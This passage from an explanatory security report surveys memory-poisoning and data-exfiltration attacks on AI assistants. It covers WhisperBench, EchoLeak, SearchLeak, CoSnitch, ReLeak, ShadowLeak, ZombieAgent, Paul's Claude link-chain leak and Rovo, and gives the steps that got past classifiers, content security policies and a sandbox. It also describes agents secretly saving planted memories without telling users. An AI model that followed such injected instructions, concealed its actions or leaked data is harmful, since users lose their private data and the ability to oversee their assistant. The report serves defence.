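In July 2026, Zhang and colleagues added the condition that the user must not notice the attack. The attacker could send only one email and received no feedback. To write that email, they trained a language model against a copy of a typical agent on their own computer. They rewarded the model when the copy saved the false memory without mentioning it in its visible reply. Their benchmark, WhisperBench, delivered the email through a real mail server among harmless messages. An attack counted only if the agent saved the memory, didn't mention it to the user and later acted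 on it.

In background work, the attack succeeded on 87.5% of 56 cases kept out of training against OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, and on 71.4% against an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Code software with Sonnet 4.6. The rates fell to 75.0% and 48.2% when a user had asked the agent to check the mail. The benchmark favours the attacker in one respect, because the researchers started with 200 candidate cases and kept only the 108 in which the false memory, inserted by hand, changed the behaviour of OpenClaw with GPT-5.4. The results are therefore better evidence about secret saving than about how often a random false memory would matter.

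In *Breaking Opus 4.7 with ChatGPT (Hacking Claude's Memory)*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, Rehberger describes attacking Claude Opus 4.7 with an image made by ChatGPT that contained a puzzle and some invented facts about the user. He asked Claude to analyse the image ten times, and in five of those trials Claude saved the false facts, including a wrong name, age and job. Every time, its reasoning raised the possibility of an injection or questioned whether to save the facts. Ten trials leave the true rate very uncertain, but they show that recognising an attack doesn't guarantee resisting it. Claude's instructions told it never to save commands word for word, and Rehberger found instructions harder to plant than facts. Anthropic closed his report as a safety issue, and has since released newer Opus models and redesigned Claude's memory.

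### What a stored rule can do

In July 2026, Gadgil and colleagues skipped the first phase by putting harmful rules directly into a fictional user's memory files. They tested two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, with ten trials for each combination of model and rule. They had first tried to get outside content written into those files, but simple attempts failed. This is some evidence of resistance, because the files told the agents to save useful information freely and without asking.

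Once a rule was in the files, whether the models followed it depended on how harmful it looked. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 never followed a rule to add code that would expose the user's private login key. They followed a rule to install software with known security flaws in nine and eight of ten trials, respectively, perhaps because installing software is a normal part of setting up a project. GPT-5.2 never installed the software, but only because it left that step to the user, and it copied the rule into a more trusted file.

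Huang, Zhang and Jia's attack in *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) comes closest to the example of Marta's dinner. In September 2026, they hid rules in 360 texts, images and PDFs and gave these to OpenClaw and Claude Code along with harmless quiz questions. One rule was to invite an outsider to every calendar event the agent created. The others were to copy the attacker into emails, copy private documents into shared ones or add personal details to web forms.

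OpenClaw saved the rules in 73.7% of attempts and leaked data in 55.5% of later trials. Claude Code saved them in 66.9% of attempts and leaked data in 81.7% of later trials. The leak rate must be a share of sessions that began with a rule already in memory, because otherwise it couldn't exceed the save rate. The calendar rule was especially effective, leaking event details in 87.8% of later trials on OpenClaw and 96.7% on Claude Code. In a follow-up with one of the models, its effect persisted through five harmless tasks, with leak rates of 86.7% and 93.3%.

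These rates come from tests on different models than those in the failed attempts by Gadgil and colleagues, which may explain the apparent contradiction. Huang and colleagues ran both agents with models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family. The attacker's effort also matters. Zhang and colleagues tried five handwritten attacks on GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6, and all of them failed, but their trained attacker usually succeeded. An owner whose agent resists a few obvious injections therefore has little evidence that it would resist a determined attacker.

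### Checking memories before saving them

*The Price of Safety* (2026) groups defences by when they act: before the agent saves a memory, when it loads one, or just before a memory affects a decision. Checking before the agent saves a memory can prevent the whole problem, but the least evidence is available then because the agent hasn't yet done anything harmful.

Dash, Ge and colleagues tested four programs that scan incoming text for injections. The best, PromptArmor, caught 67.67% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless text. It caught 84.44% of attacks with recognisable patterns but only 42.50% of those that looked like ordinary information. Adapting it to memory attacks didn't help. Another scanner, DataSentinel, missed 91.59% of the attack emails that Zhang and colleagues generated.

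Pulipaka and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, to tell clean documents from poisoned ones using a model's internal activity as it read them. The best probes for each model scored between 0.93 and 0.99 on AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random poisoned document above a random clean one. Guessing would score 0.5. As few as 125 training documents were enough for a score above 0.95.

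Probes are promising, but Marta can't add one to ChatGPT or Claude, because only someone running the model can see its internal activity. A probe trained on one model performed close to chance on another until the researchers mathematically aligned the two models' activity, which raised its scores to between 0.74 and 0.85. Every detector also has trouble with rare attacks. If one document in 10,000 is poisoned, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of clean documents raises about 100 false alarms for each real attack.

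Developers can also tell the model not to save anything from outside without asking. Huang and colleagues put such a reminder before and after the user's request. In the calendar tests, it reduced saving from images and PDFs to between 0% and 6.7%, but agents still saved the rule from plain text 66.7% of the time on OpenClaw and 84.4% on Claude Code. The reminder also told the agent to get confirmation before sharing information because of a stored rule, but poisoned memory still led to a leak in 96.7% of later calendar trials on both agents. Pulipaka and colleagues had more success with automatically refined instructions, which cut saving by Kimi K2.6 to 6.2%, but the rate rose again to 64.6% when the attacker adapted.

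In both cases, the model decides whether to ask. A stricter design has ordinary code hold every new memory until the user approves it. Users might tolerate the number of questions, since the ChatGPT users in the earlier study had about 32 memories each, collected over at least three months. But an agent that writes notes every day would ask far more often. Approval also works only if the user can recognise a bad entry. Marta would probably reject a rule to invite a stranger to her dinners, but she might approve a wrong telephone number for her clinic.

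### Recording where a memory came from

Software can record the source of every memory and give the memory only as much authority as its source deserves. In *Ask, Forget, Repair*, Motwani (2026) measured the benefits and drawbacks of this approach. She simulated 60 sessions of an office assistant with six models and planted 150 false items for each one. In one condition, memories from outside were labelled as such, but the model could still act on them. In another, code blocked important actions based on such memories until the user confirmed them. The simulated user approved one in ten false items.

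| Model | Attacks that succeeded with no defence | With labels shown | With labels enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% |

For four of the six models, showing the label was almost enough to stop the attacks. An owner can't rely on this, because a product may change models without much notice. Enforcement worked for all six, and the remaining attacks on Llama succeeded only because the simulated user approved them. When that user approved half of the false items, the attack success rate on Llama rose to about 15%.

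When nobody was attacking, enforcement reduced the share of requests that each assistant completed correctly without involving the user to 86%, a loss of 3 to 14 percentage points. Each genuine fact from outside, such as a supplier's new bank account, needed one exchange with the user before it counted as the user's own statement. With the careful models, labels without enforcement interrupted the user more often. Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku completed only 70% to 75% of requests without involving the user, because the software merged the user's answers with outside entries on the same subject. The merged entry counted as untrusted, so the assistant asked again.

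Stricter filtering can reduce legitimate actions much more. Motwani cites an experiment by Cerruti and colleagues in which filtering memories by source reduced them from 93% to 53%. The zeros in the table are a best case, because Motwani's own attacks were simple and didn't adapt to the defence, and her simulated user always knew the right answer.

*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how an agent condenses outside text until the suspicious wording and the source are gone but the instruction survives. In a later session, the instruction looks like something the user once said. The software therefore has to keep the source label in a separate record and preserve it through every summary, because the model may rewrite a label stored in the memory's own text.

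### Reviewing what the assistant has saved

The easiest useful measure may be to ask the assistant what it did. Zhang and colleagues added a sentence to the user's request asking the agent to report what it had checked and which actions it had taken. Against OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, complete secret attacks fell from 75.0% to 1.8%. The agent still saved the false memory in 67.9% of cases, but it usually disclosed this. With Sonnet 4.6, the rate of complete secret attacks fell less, from 48.2% to 23.2%. The added sentence helps only if Marta reads the report and deletes the false entry. The researchers tested it only on work the user had asked for, so it may not help with mail the assistant checks on its own at night.

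An agent can warn the user about a malicious rule and still leave it in memory. When Gadgil and colleagues gave Opus 4.7 the same harmful rule in two separate sessions, the rule was still in the files afterwards in 96.7% of sequences. When the rule promoted a credit card, Opus recognised the injection, ignored it and offered to delete it. Asking first is sensible, because an agent that deletes rules on its own judgment could also delete the user's real ones. But a weaker model that later uses the same files might follow the rule. In *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (Santos de Moura and Güler, 2026), coding agents that flagged a memory file as an attack still produced vulnerable code.

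Marta should therefore look through the entries herself, especially after the assistant has handled a stranger's document. She should check for email and web addresses she doesn't recognise, standing rules that send or share something, and preferences she doesn't remember stating. She can do this in OpenClaw's plain text files and in Claude's list of notes, but less reliably in ChatGPT, whose summary can be incomplete. Plausible false facts will be hard to find in any of them.

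### Restoring memory after an incident

If the software has recorded the source of each memory, it can remove everything that came from a malicious email. Motwani tested this by withdrawing every document that had carried a planted item. No planted items remained when memories had source labels, but without labels, 67% to 93% of the planted items the models had saved were still there. She didn't measure how many genuine memories were also removed. Her software gave every outside fact from one session the same source, so a true fact saved in the same session as a false one would also have been removed. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) describes this mixing of good and bad entries as a main difficulty in repairing memory, and proposes gradually weakening suspicious memories while reinforcing good ones.

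If entries have no source records, the owner can restore an earlier copy of the whole memory. None of these studies measures how well this works, and Motwani cites a survey that lists it as a research gap. The main difficulty is choosing which copy to restore. A poisoned entry can go unused for weeks, so last week's backup may contain it too, while an older one lacks everything the assistant has learned since.

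With OpenClaw, Marta could save a dated copy of the memory files every week. After an incident, she should first turn off the assistant's background work and its ability to send anything. She can then compare the current files with older copies to find when the bad entry appeared, restore the last copy without it and add back later genuine entries by hand. She also has to delete the email or document the bad entry came from, along with old chats and summaries that repeat it, because the assistant could otherwise read the instruction and save it again. Restoring memory doesn't undo what the assistant has already done, so she also needs to check her sent mail and remove the stranger from her calendar events.

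## Stopping leaks through displayed images and links

An attacker can use an injected instruction to steal Marta's data only if the data has a way out, whether the instruction came in today's mail or has been in memory for weeks. Sometimes the assistant can leak the data just by showing her an answer, without sending a message.

### How showing an answer sends data

A model writes its answer as plain text, with marks for headings, links and images. The chat window turns those marks into formatting. For an image, the text contains only an address, so the browser or app has to request the picture from the server at that address. The server receives the full address and usually logs it.

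A web address can carry text as well as the name of a site. When Marta uses a search engine, her search words usually appear in the address of the results page. Suppose an email has misled her assistant into adding an image to its answer about the dinner, and the image's address points to the attacker's server and contains her backup bank code. Her browser requests the image as soon as the answer appears, and the attacker finds the code in the server's log. The address doesn't have to lead to a picture, so Marta may see only a broken image. Marketers use the same mechanism when they put invisible images in emails to learn when recipients open them.

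A link can carry data in the same way, but the data normally isn't sent until someone clicks the link. Many messaging apps, however, fetch a linked page to show a preview, so the attacker's server may receive the address, and the data in it, before anyone clicks. This matters for agents such as OpenClaw that answer through WhatsApp or Telegram.

An assistant that can read mail but has no tools for sending it or opening web pages can still leak private information if its chat window loads images from any address the model writes.

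### Early chatbots and their fixes

Researchers found the problem soon after chatbots began reading outside content. In 2023, Johann Rehberger reported that ChatGPT, Microsoft's Bing Chat and Google's Bard could leak data through displayed images. Microsoft responded by limiting the sites from which Bing Chat could load images. Bard already had such a limit, but Rehberger got around it with a Google service that let anyone run a small program at a Google address. Google fixed this about a month after his report.

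OpenAI added a check on image addresses to ChatGPT in December 2023. The check didn't cover all of its apps at first, so Rehberger's memory attack could still send data out of the macOS app in 2024. These products have changed a great deal since then, and Bing Chat and Bard are now Copilot and Gemini. The same leak kept appearing in other products, and Willison (2025) noted in a blog post about EchoLeak that he had already seen it in a dozen.

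### How EchoLeak got past Microsoft's protections

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's workplace applications. The security company Aim Security disclosed it in June 2025. Fortune (2025) reported it as the first known zero-click attack on an AI agent, meaning one that needs no action by the victim beyond ordinary use of the assistant.

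The attacker only had to send an employee an email. When the employee later asked Copilot a work question, Copilot searched the mailbox for relevant material and could retrieve the attacker's email too. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explains that his team made this more likely by writing a long email that covered many ordinary office subjects.

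Microsoft's first protection was a classifier meant to stop injections before they reach the model. The researchers got past it by wording their instructions as if to the email's recipient, without mentioning an AI. Work emails often contain instructions to their recipients, so a classifier that blocked all such text would block much of the mail that Copilot is supposed to read.

The second protection removed links to outside sites from Copilot's answers, but it missed links written in a less common format that the chat window also supported. At this point, the researchers could steal data if the employee clicked such a link.

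Using an image removed the need for a click, because the browser loads images automatically. Microsoft's filter had the same gap for images as for links.

Copilot's content security policy still blocked the browser from contacting the attacker's server. A website sends this policy to the browser to list the sites from which the page may load images and other material. Ordinary browser code enforces the policy, so persuasive text can't override it as it might override a model's instructions. Copilot's list for images had 29 entries, 11 of which covered whole families of addresses. The researchers looked for a permitted service that would fetch an outside address. One in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing product, would do so only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. A service in Microsoft Teams had no such condition. The browser contacted Teams, as the policy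 allowed, and Teams passed the request and the data in it to the attacker.

Copilot normally names the sources of its answers, which might have drawn attention to the researchers' strange email, but the email got Copilot to leave that reference out. According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), the victim would have seen only what looked like a broken link or image.

The attack could take anything in Copilot's context window, including the chat history and any mail, files or Teams messages that Copilot had retrieved, but not the rest of the employee's account. Aim reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft began fixing it in April and completed the fix on its own servers in May, before the flaw was made public on 11 June. Customers had nothing to install, and Ravia thinks no setting available to their administrators would have prevented the attack. Microsoft confirmed that no customers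 had been affected.

Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft began removing the less common links and embedded images from outside content before the model reads it. They also recommend separating outside text from the user's documents, for example with tags that tell the model not to obey the outside text, and argue that strict separation could have blocked EchoLeak. Given what Ye and colleagues found about role tags, tags alone probably wouldn't have blocked it, because the EchoLeak email sounded like an ordinary work request.

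### Four more attacks on Copilot

Researchers have since disclosed four more attacks on Copilot, two on Copilot Personal (the consumer version) and two on Microsoft 365 Copilot. These attacks provide some evidence about whether Microsoft's fixes hold.

| Attack | Reported to Microsoft | Fixed | User action needed | Data reachable | What passed the data on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | January 2025 | May 2025 | None beyond using Copilot | Chats, plus mail, files and Teams messages Copilot had retrieved | Microsoft Teams |
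| Reprompt | August 2025 | January 2026 | One click | Name, location, details from past chats | Copilot, in exchanges with the attacker's server |
| SearchLeak | Before 4 June 2026 | By mid-June 2026 | One click | Mail, calendar, company files | Bing image search |
| CoSnitch | December 2025 | 18 August 2026 | One click | Connected mail, drives and calendar, past chats, memories | Copilot's tool for fetching web pages |
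| ReLeak, images | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 15 November 2026 | None beyond using Copilot | Company data open to the user | Bing |
| ReLeak, generated files | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 11 November 2026 | None beyond using Copilot | Company data open to the user | Microsoft's background file processing |
| ReLeak, code sandbox | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 17 September 2026 | None beyond using Copilot | Company data open to the user | Nothing, since the code contacted the attacker's server directly |

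#### Reprompt

The Reprompt attack began with a link to Microsoft's own Copilot site that contained a request, which Copilot carried out when the victim clicked. Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026) reports that the security company Varonis used the attack to obtain the target's name, location and details of events from past chats. The attack continued even if the victim closed the chat.

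After the first request, the attacker's server sent new requests based on Copilot's earlier answers. The Cloud Security Alliance, which republished Varonis's account, points out that this hid the attack's real purpose. Anyone inspecting the original link would have seen only the first step.

#### SearchLeak

Varonis then tried the same kind of link on the search feature of Microsoft 365 Copilot, which finds mail, meetings and files across a company. *SearchLeak* (2026) reports that the link worked, which surprised the researchers because the business version was supposed to have stronger protections.

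One of those protections made the browser treat Copilot's answer as plain text, so that it would show an image's markup instead of loading the image. But the protection took effect only after Copilot had finished writing. The browser displays answers as they are written, so it had already requested the image. The content security policy blocked the attacker's server but allowed Bing, whose image search fetches a picture from any address it receives. Bing therefore sent the stolen data to the attacker.

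In the demonstration, the leaked data was the subject line of an email. Subject lines can contain login codes that are valid for several minutes, so even a very small leak can help an attacker take over an account. Copilot could also access any other company data the victim was allowed to see, such as salary information and acquisition plans.

#### CoSnitch

CoSnitch (CVE-2026-24301, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot*) was another link that made Copilot Personal act without the user pressing Enter, so Marta's habit of reading a request before sending it wouldn't have protected her. In tests described in Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026), Copilot searched a connected Gmail account and retrieved a message containing a password. The data left through Copilot's own web requests, which controls on displayed images don't affect. A related flaw let a web page poison Copilot's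 memory.

Varonis found the undocumented setting behind the attack by asking Copilot why such an attack was impossible. Its answer listed the protections and described the setting. Microsoft took about eight months to fix the flaws.

#### ReLeak

Simonovich (2026), *ReLeak*, which Cato Networks published on 3 December 2026, describes three new zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. The same team had found EchoLeak at Aim Security, which Cato bought in September 2025. All three attacks began with an email that the victim didn't have to open. The instructions in it looked like legitimate requests and got past Microsoft's injection classifier, according to Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*.

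The first route again used an image. Copilot put confidential information into the image's address, the browser contacted Bing, and Bing contacted the attacker's server.

The second attack made Copilot write a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file containing a link with confidential data in its address. Copilot saved the file to the company's online storage, where Microsoft's software processed it in the background and fetched the link. *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the data left between one and eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if nobody opened the file. Controls that monitor only the chat window would not have detected this.

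The third used Copilot's code interpreter, which runs small programs for tasks such as analysing a spreadsheet. These programs run in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what they can do. Microsoft guarantees in its documentation that the sandbox has no incoming or outgoing network traffic, but the researchers bypassed this restriction and sent data directly to an outside server. Other Microsoft products for building agents use the same interpreter, though nobody has confirmed that they had the flaw.

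Cato found these routes using AI agents, which wrote test cases, analysed Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next attempt. Attackers can automate the same work, so they may quickly find gaps that would take a person weeks to find by hand.

#### How serious the flaws were

CVSS, the usual severity scale, runs from 0 to 10. EchoLeak scored 9.3, according to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*. Microsoft rated SearchLeak "critical" under its own system but gave it a CVSS score of 6.5, which counts as medium. vuln.today's *Microsoft 365 Copilot CVE-2026-42824* (2026) lists 7.5 and attributes it to the US National Vulnerability Database, but The Next Web found 6.5 there too.

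The disagreement may be over whether the attack requires a click. With everything else unchanged, the CVSS formula gives 6.5 if the victim has to act and 7.5 if not. A similar change may explain why the score for ReLeak's code interpreter flaw rose from 7.4 to 8.6. For Marta, the difference in risk is smaller than the scores suggest, because people click on links to familiar sites all the time.

Neither Microsoft nor the researchers know of anyone using these flaws against real victims, but the strength of the evidence varies. Microsoft runs the servers that passed the data on, so it can look for past misuse in a way that outside researchers can't. For ReLeak, *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the statement to Cato, which has only its own customers and research to go by. Victims would have had little to report, since they would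 have seen at most an odd answer.

### Why permitted sites keep leaking data

The Teams and Bing routes both worked because a content security policy controls which server the browser contacts, but not what that server does next. If a permitted service fetches whatever address it receives, an attacker can use it to reach any server. Security engineers have known about this flaw, called server-side request forgery, for more than a decade.

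Services that fetch web content are common because they are useful. Teams fetches web pages to show previews, and Bing's image search fetches pictures to analyse them. Neither feature leaks anything when a person uses it normally, but either can leak private data when combined with a model that can read that data and write web addresses.

Bing was on the list of permitted sites that Ravia published in June 2025. A year later, SearchLeak used it to get data out. Microsoft fixed SearchLeak, but by 20 August 2026 Cato had reported another attack that sent data through Bing. Either Microsoft had fixed an earlier step in SearchLeak and left Bing available, or it had blocked one way of using Bing and missed another. Either way, removing Bing from the list, or stopping it from fetching addresses in requests from Copilot, would have protected users better.

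The owner of an agent should therefore check every permitted site, even if a trustworthy company runs it. A site is unsafe as an image source if any service there will fetch an address supplied by someone else, or if strangers can have their own space on the site and see who requests something from it, as Rehberger could with Google's service in 2023. Entries that cover a whole family of addresses are especially hard to check, because the company may add a new service under one of them at any time.

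Checking addresses for suspicious text is a weaker solution because attackers can encode the data so that it doesn't look like a password, as Varonis did in CoSnitch. They can also avoid putting the data in the address. If an attacker prepares 1,000 ordinary-looking image addresses, the model's choice of one reveals three digits, so two images are enough for a six-digit code. It is safer to have ordinary code choose the images and to prevent the model from writing or selecting addresses after it has read private data.

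### Microsoft's layered defence

In July 2025, Microsoft's security team described a layered defence against indirect prompt injection that doesn't rely on any one of these controls. The first layer makes injections less likely to work, partly by marking outside text so that the model can tell it apart from the user's request. A classifier then looks for injections that might still succeed. Further layers limit the damage by restricting access to data, asking users for consent and using ordinary code to block known ways of getting data out.

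This is a reasonable approach, since every layer can fail. If failures were random and independent, four layers that each missed one attack in ten would together miss only one in 10,000. But attackers search for failures. Once Ravia's team had found a kind of link that the filter missed, it could use that kind of link every time. The layers made EchoLeak harder to develop, but not much less reliable once it was ready.

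Faisal quotes Cato as saying that "too little progress has been made" in the year after EchoLeak. Cato sells protection for AI systems, so it benefits when customers distrust the protection they already have. Its evidence on injection is still strong, because the same team got past the same type of classifier with the same kind of email in three separate attacks.

The record on outbound channels is more mixed. None of the later attacks is known to have used the Teams service that EchoLeak used, so that fix seems to have held. But two of ReLeak's routes relied on Copilot's ability to create files and run code, so Microsoft was adding possible ways for data to leave while closing old ones. Reprompt affected a different Copilot product and entered through a link instead of an email, so The Next Web oversimplifies when it describes EchoLeak, Reprompt and SearchLeak as each bypassing protections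 that the previous fix should have established. ReLeak's use of Bing is the clearest failure, because Varonis had published that route in June and advised companies to review permitted sites that fetch outside addresses.

Microsoft closed the most direct route, a hole in the code sandbox, four to seven weeks after Cato's reports, compared with about 12 to 16 weeks for the other two.

### Choosing among the controls

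| Control | What it stops | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loading no remote images | All leaks through images in the chat window | Clicked links, generated files, requests by tools or code | No photos or charts from the web |
| A strict list of permitted sites | Images loaded directly from an attacker's server | Permitted services that pass requests on | Some missing images, and regular checks of the list |
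| Removing outside links | Leaks that need a click | Links in a form the filter doesn't recognise | The user can't easily open sources |
| Showing full addresses | Some clicks, if the user notices something odd | Images and previews that load automatically, encoded data | Longer, less readable answers |
| Switching off link previews | Leaks before a click in messaging apps | Clicked links | No title or picture beside a link |

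Blocking remote images is the best starting point for an agent that handles private data. It doesn't depend on recognising an injection, and it would have stopped the image routes in EchoLeak, SearchLeak and ReLeak, whichever Microsoft service passed the data on. Marta would lose only the photos of restaurants in her assistant's answers, which she could still see on the restaurants' own sites. A developer who wants to keep images can have ordinary code fetch a fixed set of them before the model reads any private data, and store copies for the chat window to use.

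A strict list of allowed sites makes more sense as a second barrier. It is also the main option for products that need images, but it should include only the exact locations of the product's own images. Allowing everything that belongs to the same company makes the list easier to maintain, but Microsoft's experience suggests that it also makes the list much easier for attackers to bypass.

Removing links is more disruptive than removing images because people need links to check what an assistant tells them. If Marta's assistant recommends a restaurant for its low-salt menu, she should be able to open the menu. A compromise is to keep links that the search tool returned and remove any that the model has written or changed. An attacker could still leak a little information through which links the assistant shows, but could no longer put a whole letter into an address.

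Whatever the rule, the software has to apply it to the answer in the form the browser will display. EchoLeak's links escaped because the filter and the chat window parsed the same text differently. trackr.live's *The Model Writes the URL That Leaks Your Data* warns that a filter based on known link forms will miss a form its developers didn't list. The better method is to convert the answer to its displayed form first, then remove every image or link that isn't explicitly allowed. SearchLeak shows that this has to happen before each piece of the answer appears, even if it slows the answer slightly. Files that the agent creates need the same treatment before it saves them, because other software may open them automatically.

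Showing full web addresses protects users the least. It helps them spot links to unfamiliar sites, but the links in SearchLeak and CoSnitch led to real Microsoft addresses, and most people can't tell encoded private data from the long codes in ordinary web addresses. Images usually load before anyone can read their addresses.

Link previews are easy to overlook because the messaging app fetches them, not the agent. Depending on the app, the request may come from the sender's device, the recipient's device or the app company's servers. A content security policy on the agent's website has no effect on any of these requests. Telegram lets the program that sends a message turn off its preview, so an agent's developer can turn off previews for every reply. If an app has no such setting, the agent can leave links out of its messages and show them in a separate window that doesn't load previews.

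Marta can't change the content security policy of ChatGPT, Claude or Copilot, so she must rely on their makers for most of this protection. If she runs an agent herself, she can block remote images, turn off previews and prevent the agent from putting outside links into the files it creates. She can also disconnect accounts she rarely uses with the assistant, which Varonis recommends because it limits the data a future leak could expose.

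## Stopping leaks through web requests and other tool calls

Marta's assistant can still make web requests even with images turned off in the chat window. When she asks for a restaurant, its maker's servers may fetch web pages, and her browser's restrictions don't apply there. The assistant also passes information to other programs in the arguments of its tool calls. Any of these web requests or tool calls can leak her private information.

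### How a tool that only reads can leak

To open a web page, the assistant has to tell a server which page to send. This request is a message to the server's owner, even if the tool can't fill in a form or post a comment. Developers call such tools read-only because they can't change anything, but they can still disclose information.

The most direct leak is a web request with private text in its address, as with images. Arguments to other tools can leak private text in the same way. For example, a restaurant-booking add-on might have a field for special requests, and its supplier receives whatever the model writes there, which could include a medical diagnosis.

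A developer can stop the model from writing web addresses and let it choose only among existing links, but the choice still conveys information. If the assistant picks one of two links depending on whether Marta has a job interview, the site's owner learns whether she has one, which is one bit of information. A choice among N equally likely links conveys log₂ N bits, so one choice among 26 links conveys about 4.7 bits, as much as a random letter of the alphabet.

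The blogger dyb, in *The Read-Only Lie*, calls this a covert channel, a term from 1973 for a path that nobody designed to carry information. The timing and order of requests and the choice of tool can also carry information. Developers can make leaks smaller and slower, but they can't yet show that they have closed every such channel in an agent, because nobody has listed them all.

### How Claude's web tool leaked three facts

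In July 2026, the researcher Ayush Paul used such choices to extract personal facts from Claude. Willison (2026), in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets*, describes the protection Paul bypassed. Anthropic had designed web_fetch, Claude's tool for opening web pages, to open only exact addresses that the user had entered or that Claude's search tool had returned. Ordinary code enforced this rule, so if an injected instruction told Claude to add Marta's salary to an attacker's address and open it, the code would block the request, however convincing the instruction was.

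As an exception to the rule, the tool could also open links on pages it had already fetched, for example to get from a restaurant's home page to its menu. But whoever writes a page chooses its links. Paul built a website for a fake coffee shop that persuaded Claude to follow one link after another, and the sequence of links recorded in the site's log spelled out facts from Claude's memory. The code didn't block these requests because Claude never wrote an address itself.

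Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer. According to dyb, Paul had never told Claude the city, but Claude inferred it from the name of a school programming contest. Deleting a fact from memory may therefore not protect it if the assistant can infer it from what remains.

The leak was very small. Each page offered 27 links, so each choice of link could convey about 4.75 bits. dyb estimates that the attack took about 30 requests and could convey up to 143 bits. At that rate, a long letter from Marta's clinic would take thousands of requests. A six-digit login code contains just under 20 bits, so a limit on requests would protect the letter much better than the code.

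Paul's site showed the attack only to Claude, so a user who opened the same page would have seen nothing suspicious. Anthropic fixed the flaw by removing web_fetch's ability to follow links on pages it had fetched. It paid Paul no bounty (a reward for reporting flaws), saying it had already found the problem internally. This implies that Anthropic knew about the flaw while it could still be exploited, but it is unclear for how long.

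Anthropic had disclosed this exception in its documentation for developers, which Willison quoted in September 2025 in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*. The documentation listed links from earlier fetches among the permitted addresses and warned that some risk remained. Willison concluded that the version in the Claude app couldn't leak data, because Claude couldn't open addresses it had constructed. Paul's attack got around this limit by having Claude select from addresses that somebody else had constructed. Testing such a rule should therefore include checking how many permitted addresses an attacker can supply.

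### Similar leaks from other agents

Researchers have found related flaws in ChatGPT, Grok, Atlassian's Rovo and other parts of Claude.

| Case | Data reached | Where the data went | Reported or published | State of the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShadowLeak, ChatGPT | Names and addresses in Gmail | Attacker's server | Reported 18 June 2025 | Fixed early August 2025 |
| ZombieAgent, ChatGPT | Connected accounts, chats, memories | Attacker's server | Reported 26 September 2025 | Fixed 16 December 2025 |
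| File service, Claude | A past chat | Attacker's Anthropic account | Reported 25 October 2025 | Later restricted, according to dyb |
| File service, Claude Cowork | Files the agent could read | Attacker's Anthropic account | Published January 2026 | Permissions tightened, according to dyb |
| Claudy Day, Claude | Chat history, memories | Attacker's Anthropic account | Published 18 March 2026 | Injection fixed first, the other flaws later |
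| Hidden sandbox path, ChatGPT | Messages, uploaded files | Public internet | Published 30 March 2026 | Fixed 20 February 2026 |
| Rovo | Work tickets, documents | Attacker's server | Reported 23 May 2026 | Still open more than two months later |
| Grok | Name, rough location, subscription level, chat | Attacker's server | Reported 3 June 2026 | No patch by late August 2026 |
| Shared package service, ChatGPT | Gmail, chats, files | Another user's ChatGPT session | Published September 2026 | OpenAI took the service out of use |

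#### ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent

*ShadowLeak*, by the security company Radware, describes a zero-click attack on Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that gathers material for a report. When a user asked for a report on their mail, one malicious email in the inbox could make the agent send personal details from other emails to an attacker. The web request carrying those details came from OpenAI's servers, so an employer monitoring its own network would not have seen it. OpenAI already checked the addresses of images that ChatGPT displayed, but Radware found no comparable limit on the pages Deep Research could open.

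Radware reports that the final version worked every time in repeated tests. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) gives a 50% success rate for an example that closely matches one of Radware's published emails. The two companies may have tested different versions of the email or of ChatGPT.

OpenAI then stopped ChatGPT from modifying addresses. Radware's *ZombieAgent* shows that this wasn't enough, because ChatGPT could still choose among fixed addresses the attacker supplied. Radware reported this more than nine months before Paul published a similar attack on Claude.

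Radware also made ZombieAgent persist by using a shared file to plant rules in ChatGPT's memory. ChatGPT then leaked data before answering each message. The researchers also altered a stored medical history, which led ChatGPT to give harmful advice. OpenAI had blocked memory in any chat that had already used a connected account, but ChatGPT could still read its memory first and use the account afterwards. According to *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, OpenAI responded by restricting which links from emails ChatGPT may open, partly by checking whether they appear in a well-known public index.

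#### Rovo

Rovo is an agent for Atlassian's workplace products, including the task tracker Jira and the document store Confluence. PromptArmor (the security company, not the injection scanner of the same name) reports in *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* that nothing stopped Rovo from opening a web address it had written itself. An instruction hidden in an uploaded file could therefore make Rovo send out tickets, documents and data from connected services. A user who reopened the chat later would have seen only the suggested ticket updates they had requested.

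The attack worked even when an organisation had switched off web search, because that setting stopped Rovo from searching but left its tool for opening search results. Owners who switch off a feature should test whether the agent can still make requests, since a setting's name may not match what it controls.

#### Grok

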